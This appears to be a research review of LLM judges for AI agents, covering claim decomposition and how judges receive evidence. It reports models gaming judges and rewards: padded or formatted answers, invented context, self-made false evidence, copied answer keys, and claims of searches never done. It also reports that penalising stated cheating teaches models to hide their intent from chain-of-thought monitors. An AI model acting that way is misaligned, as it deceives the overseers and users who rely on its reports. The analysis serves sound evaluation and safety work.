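Blocking one exploit may lead to another. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a Qwen judge with only 3 billion parameters rewarded a model for writing a person's next line in a conversation. The model learned to write very long replies, repeat earlier lines word for word and offer several alternative lines in parentheses. When the researchers filtered out some of these habits and added a reward based on length, the model found other exploits. All of these exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge, but the researchers couldn't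 afford to train against it, so nobody knows whether the model would have learned to exploit it too.

Similar exploitation can happen without any change to the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote an agent's prompt to raise its score. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, and the system arrived at a prompt that raised the score by making the agent open every rationale with a meaningless block of them.

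### A judge that had the right answer in view

A judge can still make such errors when it has the correct answer to compare with. *When the Judge Gets Played* (April 2026), a blog post by Jinyan Su, describes an example that Su found by accident. Su had trained each of four models with four mixtures of rewards, 16 runs in all, for a project on getting models to admit when they can't answer. In some runs, GPT-4o supplied rewards by comparing the model's answers to factual questions from HotpotQA with the correct answers. GPT-4o also graded the models on SimpleQA, a second set of factual questions not used in training.

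In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA. For about 400 steps, GPT-4o marked roughly 5% of its SimpleQA answers correct. Within a few hundred more steps, that share rose to about 95%. None of the other 15 runs showed a similar rise.

Su then took a separate sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% of all answers contained the reference answer or its main words, slightly fewer than the untrained model's 8%. Su doesn't explain why the judged figure for this sample is so far below the 95% on the training curve, and the two shouldn't be combined. But even the lower figure is mostly errors, since about 85% of the answers GPT-4o accepted lacked the reference answer. Word matching can miss correct answers that are phrased differently, though probably not often enough to account for that. GPT-4o also gave nearly the same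 grades when Su repeated the grading five times, so random variation in its grading doesn't explain the errors.

The model had started to write longer answers with headers, bullet points and bold text. To test whether the layout mattered, Su asked GPT-4o to add similar formatting to other answers without changing their content, and then to grade them again. For the untrained model, the share of SimpleQA answers marked correct rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. When a different model did the reformatting, it rose to 20%. Su concludes that GPT-4o favours structured answers. That's probably right, but a stronger model might also correct some of a weaker model's answers while rewriting them, and Su doesn't report how many of the rewritten answers contained the reference answer.

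False content may have swayed the judge as well as formatting. In 55% of its HotpotQA responses, the trained model included a section of "key context" that it had made up, and such a section is part of the agent's account.

Su later replaced the judge's long instructions, which were full of examples and special cases, with five lines asking only whether the predicted answer means the same as the correct one. The problem hasn't come back in many later runs. The shorter prompt may be the reason, but the problem occurred in only one of 16 runs with the old prompt, so not seeing it again isn't strong evidence that the change fixed it.

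### A disputed result about misleading people

For a time, the best-known evidence that such training produces persuasive errors was *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2025 ICLR conference paper. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually trains a reward model to predict human preferences, then uses its scores as rewards. The paper reported that RLHF made language models better at convincing human evaluators but no better at the tasks, and that this effect was unintended. The two tasks were programming and answering a question about a long story with an argument for the answer.

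*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 post on ICLR Blogposts, traces much of the result to flaws in the setup. On the story task, the reward model was given the question, the possible answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could only score how good an argument sounded, not whether it was true. The code also cut the stories given to the model in training so short that GPT-4o estimated 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

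As in the worked example above, the model could rarely determine the right answer and the judge couldn't recognise it, so there was little to reward besides persuasiveness.

The post reports a rerun of one version of the story task in which both models received enough of the story, Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2, and the model could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it fell from about 52% to about 50%.

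They also tried the newer setup with the story cut and withheld as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as rewards rose, so the missing text can't be the only cause of the original result. The rerun covered one of the original paper's settings and didn't repeat its study with human evaluators. The original authors replied that they had limited the information deliberately to imitate real evaluators who don't have time to read everything. The original paper is still a useful warning about judges that can't see the sources, but it doesn't show that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead.

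In the rerun, accuracy rose even though the reward model still read the model's argument. So for this task, giving the judge the source was enough to make training useful, without hiding the argument from it.

### Why a grader should not read the reasoning

Persuasion is one reason to hide an agent's reasoning from the judge. Another is that scoring the reasoning changes what the model writes there.

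Suppose an agent has to write a function and finds a gap in the test that lets it return the expected outputs without computing them. It exploits the gap in two runs, stating its plan in its reasoning in one and describing an ordinary solution in the other. A grader that reads the reasoning and penalises the stated plan gives the first run a lower reward. Training then makes the agent state such plans less often, but still rewards it for cheating without stating the plan. If the grader doesn't read the reasoning, both runs earn the same reward and training puts no direct pressure on the agent to hide its plan.

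Experiments support this concern. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that penalising models for "bad thoughts" led them to hide their intentions. Losing sight of those intentions would be serious, because developers use a second model, called a monitor, to read the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says this could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs, but warns that changes in training could undermine it. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that states its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that doesn't.

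OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to the Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade the monitors that read it. This is a recommendation, and doesn't establish that all of OpenAI's earlier runs followed it. The guidelines also say that graders should penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. A grader that can't read the reasoning has to recognise those attempts from what the agent did.

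Keeping the reasoning away from the grader takes careful engineering. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

The two reasons call for different rules. To protect monitoring, a developer has to keep the reasoning out of the reward but can still let a monitor read it. To protect the judge from persuasion, the developer also has to deal with progress notes and the closing report, which OpenAI's rule doesn't cover. Hiding the reasoning from the judge may not fully shield that reasoning from the effects of the reward. The same model writes the reasoning and the report, so rewarding a persuasive report could also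 change how the model reasons.

### What a model could still exploit

If a developer withholds the whole account and scores only atomic claims with their evidence, the pass rate for persuasive wrong answers in the worked example might fall from 60% to 25%, close to the 20% for plain ones. The share of persuasive wrong answers would still grow, because training favours whichever kind of wrong answer the judge accepts more often. But it would take about 15 updates instead of three to exceed half of all answers by the same margin.

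Short inputs can trigger such errors too. The judges in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* saw only the final answer from a marked box or, if there was no box, the last 1,000 characters of the response. The researchers tried various kinds of text, including gibberish, and still found some that a judge wrongly accepted often enough to make a training test worthwhile. The fallback rule is also a weakness, because a model that leaves out the box can show the judge 1,000 characters, which is enough room for an argument.

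An agent that writes its own claims can also get a high score by leaving out the requirement it failed. Even if the claims come from the user's request, the agent may produce the material the judge treats as evidence. For example, it could create a file containing a false payment confirmation and then cite it. Rewarding agents for the evidence they choose would encourage such tricks.

Even a judge that compared claims with evidence perfectly would miss some exploits. In early test runs described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents could read the answer key by opening files that held the results of earlier evaluations. An answer copied from such a file is correct, and every claim in it may have good evidence. A judge would notice the copying only if one of the claims was about how the agent got the answer.

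It is unclear how much withholding the agent's account from the judge would help during training. None of these studies trained the same model against the same judge twice, once showing the judge the account and once withholding it. A brief search of recent papers found no other study that did, though one may exist. The rerun of the story task comes closest, but it changed the evidence and still showed the judge the argument. A direct test would give the judge the same evidence in both runs and measure the trained models' success with a check that wasn't used to set the rewards.

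## Breaking an answer into single checkable claims

An isolated check needs one claim at a time, but a single sentence in an agent's report may contain two facts, an excuse and an opinion, and refer to a file named only earlier in the conversation. A person or, more often, another language model must first split the report into atomic claims, and any mistake at that stage carries over into the verdict.

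### One report, step by step

Suppose a user tells an agent that the monthly export of orders failed for March, and asks it to find out why and fix the export without changing the orders database. The agent reports: "I fixed the export. The script now writes all 1,204 orders, and the totals match the ledger. It was failing because the new date format broke the parser. The code is much cleaner too."

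The extractor is the model that lists the statements and splits the compound ones. The second sentence joins a statement about orders to one about totals, and the phrase "all 1,204 orders" is itself compound. It means that the file contains 1,204 orders and that no March order is missing from it. A checker could count 1,204 rows and pass the whole phrase, even if the database held 1,310 orders for March. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring error of this kind, in which the model treated a multipart statement as one unit and accepted it on evidence for only part of it.

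The extractor also has to restore context, because a claim checked in isolation doesn't show which script, month or ledger the agent meant. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of John Smith, who supports government regulations in a podcast episode about electric vehicles. If the extractor writes only "John Smith supports government regulations", a fact-checker may find him opposing regulation of AI or healthcare and mark the claim false, although the original sentence was right.

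Under one proposed test, missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. A claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount and helped George W. Bush to the presidency doesn't need to name the court, since only one fits. A claim about "the ledger" in the export report does need to specify which ledger if the folder holds a draft and a final version with different totals.

Next, the extractor removes statements that nobody can check, such as the opinion "much cleaner". Vague statements are harder to deal with. Claimify, the extraction system that Metropolitansky and Larson built at Microsoft, drops a whole sentence if neither the question nor the surrounding text makes its meaning clear. This is sensible when fact-checking an article, but if a judge of agents did the same, an agent could avoid a check by writing vaguely. It would be safer to keep the statement and mark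 it undecided.

The sentence about the date format loses its causal claim if an extractor mechanically splits it into three claims: the export was failing, the date format had changed, and the parser could not read the new format. All three could be true even if an expired password had stopped the export earlier. The extractor should keep the causal claim whole and word it so that evidence could contradict it. For example, it could say that the old script fails on the March data but succeeds on the same data with the dates in the old format. If the agent never ran that comparison and the judge can't run it either, the claim stays undecided.

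Finally, the extractor records which conclusion each claim supports. The claim "I fixed the export" is itself a conclusion that depends on several of the other claims.

| Claim, with context restored | Evidence that could settle it | Conclusion that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| The edited script finishes without an error on the March data | The log of a run after the last edit | The export works |
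| The March file contains 1,204 orders | A count of its rows | The export works |
| Every March order in the database is in that file | A comparison of order numbers | The export works |
| The amounts in that file add up to the March total in the final ledger | The two totals | The export works |
| The script failed on the March data because it could not read the new date format | Two runs of the old script that differ only in the date format | The agent found the cause |

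If the last claim fails, the export may still work, but the agent hasn't answered the user's question about the cause. A later stage has to account for this when it combines the verdicts.

It isn't obvious where splitting should stop. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" clearly contains two claims, but as Metropolitansky and Larson point out, an extractor could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". A reasonable rule is to split when the parts could receive different verdicts or need different evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) supports the part of the rule about evidence. In its tests, splitting improved verdicts only when each part came with its own matching evidence. When every part came with the same evidence for the original claim, splitting did not improve verdicts on two of the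 test sets and could make them worse.

### Where the method comes from, and how well it works

Researchers developed these steps to measure how often language models state falsehoods in long answers. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, breaks a text into short factual claims and calculates the share that a knowledge source supports. Because the score is a share, a model can raise it by making fewer claims.

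Among later systems, SAFE (2024) uses a separate prompt to restore context, and VeriScore (2024) tries to extract only verifiable statements. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), designers of the splitting prompts have variously aimed for precision, verifiability, small claims and coverage of the original text.

These aims conflict, as Metropolitansky and Larson found when they compared four extractors, all using GPT-4o, on 396 answers by Microsoft Copilot. The share of claims that followed from the original text was 99% for both Claimify and VeriScore, 97% for SAFE and 89% for DnD. But VeriScore covered only 56% of the checkable details, compared with 88% for Claimify and 92% for DnD, so a judge using VeriScore's claims would have left 44% of those details unchecked.

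All four had trouble with context, and roughly one claim in five lacked context that changed either the verdict or the evidence behind it. Claimify's developers designed the tests, and GPT-4o did most of the grading, though the developers checked samples by hand.

People who checked the extracted claims by hand have found fairly few faults. For *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, researchers inspected 120 passages and the claims a model had drawn from them. Eleven had problems, mostly a slight change of meaning or an incomplete split. Correcting these by hand barely changed the overall scores, but averaging over many claims hides such faults. When a verdict requires every claim to hold, one bad split can reverse it even if the checker judges each claim correctly, a risk that *Reasoning-CV* (2025) describes.

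### Splitting compared with an equally detailed prompt

Atomic judges, which split an answer into claims, tend to have longer and more detailed prompts than holistic judges, which grade the answer as a whole. Any advantage in accuracy could therefore come from the prompt rather than the splitting. *A Matched Holistic Rubric Rivals Self-Decomposing Atomic Judges for Benchmark-Style Reference-Support Classification* (Zhang, 2026) compared the two designs using prompts of similar detail. The paper first appeared in March 2026 as *Rethinking Atomic Decomposition for LLM Judges*.

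Both judges read a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partially or not at all. The atomic judge listed the candidate's claims and checked each against the reference, all in one model call. The holistic judge followed a rubric that covered correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, and was told not to list claims. Each comparison used the same model for both judges and asked for similarly structured output. Zhang finalized three wordings of each prompt before any run.

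The questions came from three benchmarks, 200 from each. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, ASQA has ambiguous questions with more than one right answer, and QAMPARI has questions whose answers are lists. Every question came with a good answer and a flawed one, which was false in TruthfulQA and incomplete in the other two. The table gives accuracy for the atomic judge, then the holistic one.

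| Model used as judge | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5% / 97.0% | 77.8% / 85.0% | 97.5% / 99.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% / 96.8% | 56.5% / 72.0% | 92.8% / 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.3% / 93.0% | 55.0% / 69.8% | 95.3% / 99.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97.3% / 96.5% | 70.5% / 72.3% | 98.8% / 99.8% |

When the prompts were equally detailed, splitting answers into claims helped slightly on TruthfulQA and hurt on ASQA and QAMPARI. Only Gemini's gain was statistically reliable, and DeepSeek's differences could all be due to chance. The judge that split answers used 15% to 19% more tokens on ASQA and 42% to 61% more on QAMPARI. Allowing it a longer output didn't help.

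Nearly all of the holistic judge's lead came from incomplete answers. For example, one QAMPARI question asked for something that the carmaker Saipa had manufactured. The reference answer listed five models, and the candidate answer named two of them. As the atomic judge, Opus 4.6 marked both claims true and rated the answer fully supported, because it checked only claims drawn from the candidate answer. As the holistic judge, it flagged the three missing models.

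The holistic prompt had one advantage over the main atomic prompt, since only the holistic prompt mentioned completeness. But another atomic prompt included an instruction to focus on accuracy and completeness, and it did no better than the main one. With Opus 4.6 on ASQA, all three atomic prompts scored 78%, while the holistic prompts scored between 88% and 94%.

In a later revision, Zhang added a judge that took claims from the reference and checked whether the candidate contained each one. Opus 4.6 recognised 95% of the incomplete ASQA answers this way, compared with 70% as the holistic judge and 56% with claims from the candidate. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 87%, 47% and 16%. Where the claims came from mattered more than whether the judge split the answer into claims.

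Claims from the reference caused a different error. When Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote free-form answers to ASQA questions, this judge accepted only 19% to 36% of their full answers, depending on the model. Some of these rejections may have been right, since Zhang assumed that each full answer covered everything in the reference. But the other two designs accepted more of the same answers with every model.

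Whether an omission is an error depends on what the user wanted. One ASQA answer gave the date on which the states ratified the 13th Amendment, 6 December 1865. The benchmark counted it as incomplete because the reference also said when Congress had passed the amendment. Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand and disagreed with the benchmark on nine, all of them cases like this. By these labels, with Opus 4.6, the candidate-side atomic judge gave 54 correct verdicts and the holistic judge 52, while the judge with claims from the reference came last. An earlier version of the paper found the holistic judge better by both standards, but that calculation changed only the nine disputed labels and kept the benchmark's stricter standard for every other answer. A lead of two verdicts, based on one person's labels, doesn't settle which design is better.

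Poor references harmed both designs more than anything else Zhang tried. With Opus 4.6 on a sample of ASQA answers, cutting the references short lowered the atomic judge's accuracy from 74% to 50% and the holistic judge's from 86% to 62%. With no reference, both scored 38%. These figures exaggerate the damage somewhat, because Zhang kept the original labels. An answer that omits half of the full reference may cover all of a shortened one, but a judge that rates it complete is still marked wrong.

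Swapping in a wrong reference reversed between 34% and 50% of verdicts on ASQA but at most 5% on TruthfulQA, where judges can often answer from memory. A judge that keeps its verdict after the swap isn't really using the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often disregard a reference that conflicts with what they would answer from memory, even when instructed to follow it. Splitting an answer into claims therefore doesn't stop a judge from accepting a bad reference when it can't answer from memory, or from ignoring a good one when its memory is wrong.

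The study's atomic judge split the answer and checked all the claims in a single call, so the study doesn't test the isolated checks described earlier. The answers also weren't written to persuade. The study is good evidence against assuming that splitting makes a judge more accurate, but a developer might still want atomic claims so that the judge doesn't have to read the agent's account.

### Who should write the claims

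In the export example, none of the five claims covers the user's instruction to leave the orders database alone. The agent didn't mention that instruction in its report, so an extractor that works only from the report won't produce a claim about it.

If the agent writes the claims, it can deliberately leave out a requirement or substitute a weaker claim, such as "the script runs without errors" instead of "the file contains every March order". It can also present an untested assertion as background. For example, "The agent corrected the date format that had caused the failure" looks like a claim about an edit, so a checker that finds the edit may pass the whole sentence without testing whether the date format caused the failure. But the agent knows where it found each fact, so it can easily attach a locator to each claim.

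A separate extractor gains nothing from either verdict, but it makes mistakes. It may skip checkable details, as VeriScore often did, or make a precise figure vague. In Metropolitansky and Larson's example, a sentence mentions the American flag's 50 stars and 13 stripes, and a poor extractor keeps only "numerous stars and stripes". An extractor can also add an assumption while restoring context. Claimify puts inferred words in square brackets so readers can see which parts of the claim the agent didn't write.

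An extractor that reads the agent's account can be swayed by it, as a judge can. The checker can still compare an invented fact with the record, so the greater danger is that the account influences which claims the extractor writes. Given the rewritten account of the failed cruise search in *Gaming the Judge*, an extractor might write "the agent searched the site thoroughly" and nothing about the dates and durations the user had asked for. None of the experiments described so far measures how often this happens.

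A verifier prompt in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) instructs the model to treat everything in the record, including the agent's messages, as untrusted evidence and never to follow instructions found there. An extractor could use the same safeguard. It should help if an account contains instructions about which claims to write, but probably not if the account only misdescribes the task, since a misdescription contains no instruction to ignore.

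The third option is a rubric written before the run. Its author sees only the user's request, so the agent's account can't influence the rubric. For the export, it would include "the orders database is unchanged" whether or not the agent mentions the database. But its author can't foresee everything an agent might do, such as overwriting the February file. A rubric may also be too loose ("the export works"), or add a requirement the user never set, such as a particular file format. Zhang's judge with claims from the reference had a similar trade-off. It caught most omissions but rejected many full answers for lacking details that the question may not have called for.

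*FormalJudge* (2026) sets 15 yes-or-no questions in advance to detect deception by agents. One is whether the agent disclosed any problem to the user. The model that answers each question sees only the relevant part of the run. An agent can't remove questions from the list, but because the list is general, it leaves out questions specific to one task, such as one about March orders.

A judge of agents probably needs claims from two sources, a rubric and an extractor. The rubric covers what the user asked for, and the extractor covers whatever else the agent asserts, including statements the user may rely on later. If the agent also writes claims, the judge can treat them as suggestions about where to look for evidence.

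### Claims that must carry an evidence identifier

Some systems let the agent write its own claims but reject any without a source. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) describes one such system, EvidenceLoop, for agents that must find an answer by following a chain of web pages. One test question is "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" The researchers gave the agents a copy of Wikipedia modified to block the direct route, so the expected path led from Kane to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole, and then to her husband, Graham Cornes.

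Whenever an agent runs a search or opens a page, EvidenceLoop saves the full result and gives it an identifier. Agents can then work from short notes such as "Kane has brother Chad, EID-042" and fetch the original text when they need it. To propose an answer, an agent must divide it into atomic claims and attach an identifier to each. A verifier, V, then returns a verdict:

V(question, answer, {(claim₁, EID₁), …, (claimₘ, EIDₘ)}) → yes, or no with feedback

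The verifier doesn't receive the agent's reasoning. It retrieves the saved text behind every identifier and checks whether the text supports the claim, whether the claims together establish the answer, and whether the answer addresses the question. The second check matters in the Cornes case because brothers can have different fathers, so three true claims about the family don't quite prove the conclusion. This check needs all the claims at once, so it can't be done by checking each claim in isolation.

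EvidenceLoop raised the share of correct answers from 20.5% to 28.5% with one version of DeepSeek-R1 as the agent, and from 19% to 23.5% with GLM-4.5-Air. The identifiers can't account for all of the gain, since EvidenceLoop also ran several agents in parallel and over several rounds. Removing the verifier lowered a score for how well the agent searched from 71.5% to 68.6%, and a score for how well it used what it knew from 25% to 23.5%. On a benchmark of 200 questions, differences this small could be due to chance. The scores also don't measure how many wrong answers the verifier let through.

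An agent whose proposal fails learns why from the feedback and can try again. This helps an honest agent fill a gap, but it also gives a wrong answer more chances to pass. If a verifier accepted 10% of wrong proposals and its errors were independent, a wrong answer would have a 27% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

An identifier shows where a text came from but doesn't make it good evidence. EvidenceLoop's agents could choose a misleading page, but they couldn't alter its contents because the system had saved them. As noted earlier, an agent that can write files could still cite a false one of its own. *ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that test computer systems for security holes, requires its judges to cite an identifier for every score, and a separate verifier compares the judges' claims with the cited excerpts without seeing the score. To prevent a similar trick,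 it treats a citation of the agent's final report as proof only that the report contains those words. Under that rule, a judge would give no credit for "the totals match the ledger", even with an identifier attached, until something other than the report, such as the two totals, confirmed it.

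## Choosing the evidence and delivering it to the judge

A locator can lead to genuine material that is irrelevant to the claim. In the export example, a count of 1,204 rows is good evidence of the March file's size, but it can't show that the agent left the orders database alone. Before fetching anything, the developer or the system has to work out what kind of material could settle each claim.

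### What counts as evidence for each kind of claim

| Kind of claim | Example | What can settle it | What can't, though it looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact from a source | The manual gives the new date format as day first | The passage in the manual and the text around it | The agent's quotation of the manual |
| An outcome | The March file contains every March order | The file and the database as they stood when the agent stopped | A screenshot from halfway through the run |
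| A step in the process | The agent tested the script after its last edit | The log of actions, in order | The finished script |
| No change | The orders database is unchanged | Copies from before and after the run | The final copy alone |
| An absence | No other month's export failed | A check of every month | One search that found nothing |

Neither the final state nor the action log can replace the other. In Mohammadi's simulation, only the log could reveal the skipped eligibility check, while in *VeriCUA* the app's stored files showed that a claim of completion was false.

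Some claims also depend on dates and permissions. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) gives the example of an agent deciding whether an employee called Morgan could have known on 5 March that a customer was likely to leave. A report dated 12 March names that customer. The report is genuine and accurate, but it can't support a "yes" because Morgan couldn't have read it a week earlier.

In one of Flynt's test runs, the question was whether Patty, who worked in human resources, could have known about a design discussion between two colleagues. The agent found that she had attended another meeting with them and concluded that she could read the meeting transcripts. In fact, her role had no access to the transcripts. Checking this requires the company's access rules, because an attendance list only shows who was in a meeting.

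### A file that the agent never opened

Absence claims are especially hard to judge from prose, because a thorough search and a careless one can both end with "there is no such file". Flynt tested this in a simulated company with 72 people and nine systems, including email, chat and an internal wiki. GroundEval uses a program, rather than an LLM judge, to compare the agent's answer and its recorded searches with a list of requirements. For an absence claim, the list includes the places where the missing item should be.

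One question was whether somebody had created a wiki page involving an employee called Jamie on 2 March 2026. The agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered that no such page existed and that a colleague, Sam, had created the relevant one. It cited a meeting and another wiki page. But the page did exist as one of eleven items on GroundEval's list, and the agent had never opened it.

Flynt gave the question and the agent's answer to two LLM judges. Kimi-K2.6 scored the answer 0.90 out of 1 and credited the agent with checking "all Confluence activity on that date" (Confluence is wiki software). ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85, while GroundEval scored it zero.

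The comparison was uneven because GroundEval had the correct answer and the search log, while the judges had neither. The case shows that a judge can't verify a search from the agent's description of it, but not that an LLM judge would have missed the problem if it had been given the log. Flynt also chose the case as an illustration, so it can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur.

Across 39 questions of this kind, the agent's answers scored lower on average when it could search the company's files (0.359) than when it couldn't (0.487). Perhaps a short, unsuccessful search made the agent too ready to answer "no", but Flynt doesn't test this explanation.

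The list of places to search can have gaps too. GroundEval drafts its requirements from what an agent does during the task, so any system the agent never touched will be missing from the draft. A human reviewer has to notice the missing system and add it.

### Fetching evidence instead of copying it

Suppose the agent's report gives the ledger's March total as $48,210, and an extractor copies that number into the evidence for the claim "the totals match the ledger". The judge then compares the export with the agent's own number, and can pass the claim even if the ledger's real total is different. An exact quotation can also mislead the judge, because "Export finished without errors" may be a real log line from February's run instead of March's.

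A locator avoids both problems if it identifies the object, the place within it and the version, such as "row 32 of the final ledger, as saved at 14:10". The right version for a claim about an outcome is the one that existed when the agent stopped. If the claim is about what the agent found on a website, the right version is the page as it appeared on the agent's screen, since the site may have changed before the judge looks.

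Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *EVIDENT*, used saved screenshots for this reason. They gave browser agents 220 tasks on English and Korean websites and wrote down in advance what an agent would have to see to justify an answer. In one run, an agent had to report what the health website WebMD says about burnout. It replied that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition. That statement appeared nowhere in the screenshots, which showed only a list of search results with titles such as "Diabetes Burnout" and "Parental Burnout". The agent had probably relied on what it learned in training.

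They gave each run three marks, each either 1 or 0. In the formulas below, s records whether the answer appears to complete the task, e whether the required evidence appeared on the agent's screen, and g whether that evidence supports the main claims in the answer. Averaged over all the tasks, they give three success rates:

Task success = average of s

Evidence success = average of s × e

Grounded success = average of s × e × g

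Google's Gemini agent had a task success rate of 83.2% but a grounded success rate of 48.6%. In 12.7% of all runs, the answer looked successful but the required evidence had never been on screen. In another 21.8%, the evidence had been on screen but the answer claimed more than it supported. An LLM judge made these decisions. Three human reviewers checked 27 runs from the first group, and all three agreed that evidence was missing in 25 of them.

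This standard is strict, and some of the unsupported answers may have been true. That is less of a problem for prices or availability, because an agent can't know today's price without looking it up.

### How much the right source helps

Kumar and colleagues measured what a judge gains from seeing the source, using the same judge and nearly the same prompt each time. Their results come with caveats. All three authors work at a company, Hosho. Before running the experiments, they broke their predictions into 83 parts, each with its own pass mark. Of the 81 parts they tested, 50 went in the predicted direction, but only 32 met the mark. They recorded the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they wrote them. The measured differences therefore deserve more weight than the theory behind them.

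Showing judges the source document improved their accuracy most clearly in a test on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Three judges, from a cheap model to a much more expensive one, had a balanced accuracy of 56.5% to 58.7% when they saw only the claim. Guessing would give 50%. With the document, they scored 77.5% to 79.5%. On summaries of long documents in another dataset, the source raised balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%, so a judge can have the right source and still make little use of it.

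The judge raised more false alarms with the wrong document than with none. Kumar and colleagues tested this by replacing each answer's source with one of similar length that belonged to a different question. The judge averaged 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer with the wrong source, 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one. These counts are high partly because the researchers combined the complaints from three runs of the judge. The judge also found more of the real errors with the wrong source than with none (76% versus 61%), but probably only because it complained about more of the text. A broken locator that returns nothing may therefore do less harm than one that returns the wrong file.

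### When a model answer gets in the way

Many developers already have a reference answer for each question, which they could show to the judge. Kumar and colleagues tried this on news summaries, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Each article came with a summary written by a person as the reference, and the judge had to find the incorrect sentences in a different summary.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Errors it found | Correct sentences it flagged | Balanced accuracy |
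|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 56.5% |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 76.9% |
| The reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 55.2% |
| The article and the reference summary | 93% | 70% | 61.8% |

Giving the judge the reference summary along with the article undid about three-quarters of the improvement in balanced accuracy. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the relevant passage in an article. But a good summary can include facts that the reference leaves out, and the judge may flag these as unsupported even when the article supports them.

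A reference answer helped when each question had only one right answer. On a set of factual questions, the same judge reached 91.9% with the reference answer, 85.2% with the background text and 64.5% with neither. Zhang's results are consistent with this, since claims taken from a reference led the judge to reject many full answers. For an agent's task, a reference is good evidence for "the total is $48,210" but poor evidence for "the report explains the overspending", because a writer could explain the overspending in several ways.

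### How much to send, and in what form

A judge may not need the whole source. Kumar and colleagues selected the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors with only these sentences, compared with 92.7% with the full source.

When the researchers removed the selected sentences and kept the other 89% of the source, the judge still found 87.0% of the errors, but its false alarms nearly tripled. The selected sentences seem to have mainly helped the judge recognise correct statements. Even so, the judge raised slightly more false alarms with only those sentences than with the full source, 3.73 per error-free answer against 3.36, which missed the researchers' target. These counts come from only 33 error-free answers.

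Sending too much text did less damage than sending the wrong text. When the right source was mixed with ten irrelevant documents, the judge's recall of errors fell from 92.3% to 87.3%. So the main reason to shorten the source is probably cost. Shortening is also risky, because the sentences closest to a claim may not include the one that qualifies it. For example, a ledger might list the March total in one row, while the fact that it excludes refunds appears only in a footnote. It would be sensible to include some surrounding text and to let the judge return "undecided" when it needs more.

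Requiring the judge to give citations helped a little. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and told the judge to cite one for every complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the judge found almost as many errors as before. They made both changes at once, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the citations.

Asking the judge to restate the source before judging summaries of long documents lowered its balanced accuracy from 70.0% to 66.5%, even though most of the restatements were faithful.

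With screenshots, however, an extra step of this kind seems to help. Nam and colleagues had a model list the text and visual details in each screenshot, match those items to the agent's claims, and then decide whether the claims had support. Depending on the length of the run, the judge agreed with human reviewers 89% to 97% of the time when it worked from these lists and 58% to 72% when it worked from the images. The comparison is a bit unfair, because one of the image-based versions shrank the screenshots to fit the whole run and the others showed the judge only eight at a time.

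The two results may differ because a long series of screenshots is harder for a model to search than a long text. Extraction also loses information. In one of Nam and colleagues' examples, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the extracted list left out the relevant details, so the later steps couldn't confirm the answer. Keeping a locator beside each extracted item would let the judge go back to the photo.

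### Acting on a verdict that lacks evidence

Many systems have the agent revise its work based on the judge's criticism. If the judge can't see the evidence, mistaken criticism can lead the agent to introduce errors into correct work.

Kumar and colleagues tested this using requests with checkable requirements, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. Two small open models wrote 1,080 responses, which met 84% of the requirements. The models then revised their responses once, and a program checked the results.

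| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met afterwards |
|---|---|
| Complaints from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| No complaints, only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Complaints from a judge that also saw the request | 88% |
| A program's exact list of the failed requirements | 90% |

After complaints from the judge that saw only the response, the models fixed 90 failed requirements but broke 331 that they had already met. In 146 of those 331 cases, the judge hadn't mentioned the requirement, and the model broke it while changing something else. Over three rounds on a smaller set, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 68%.

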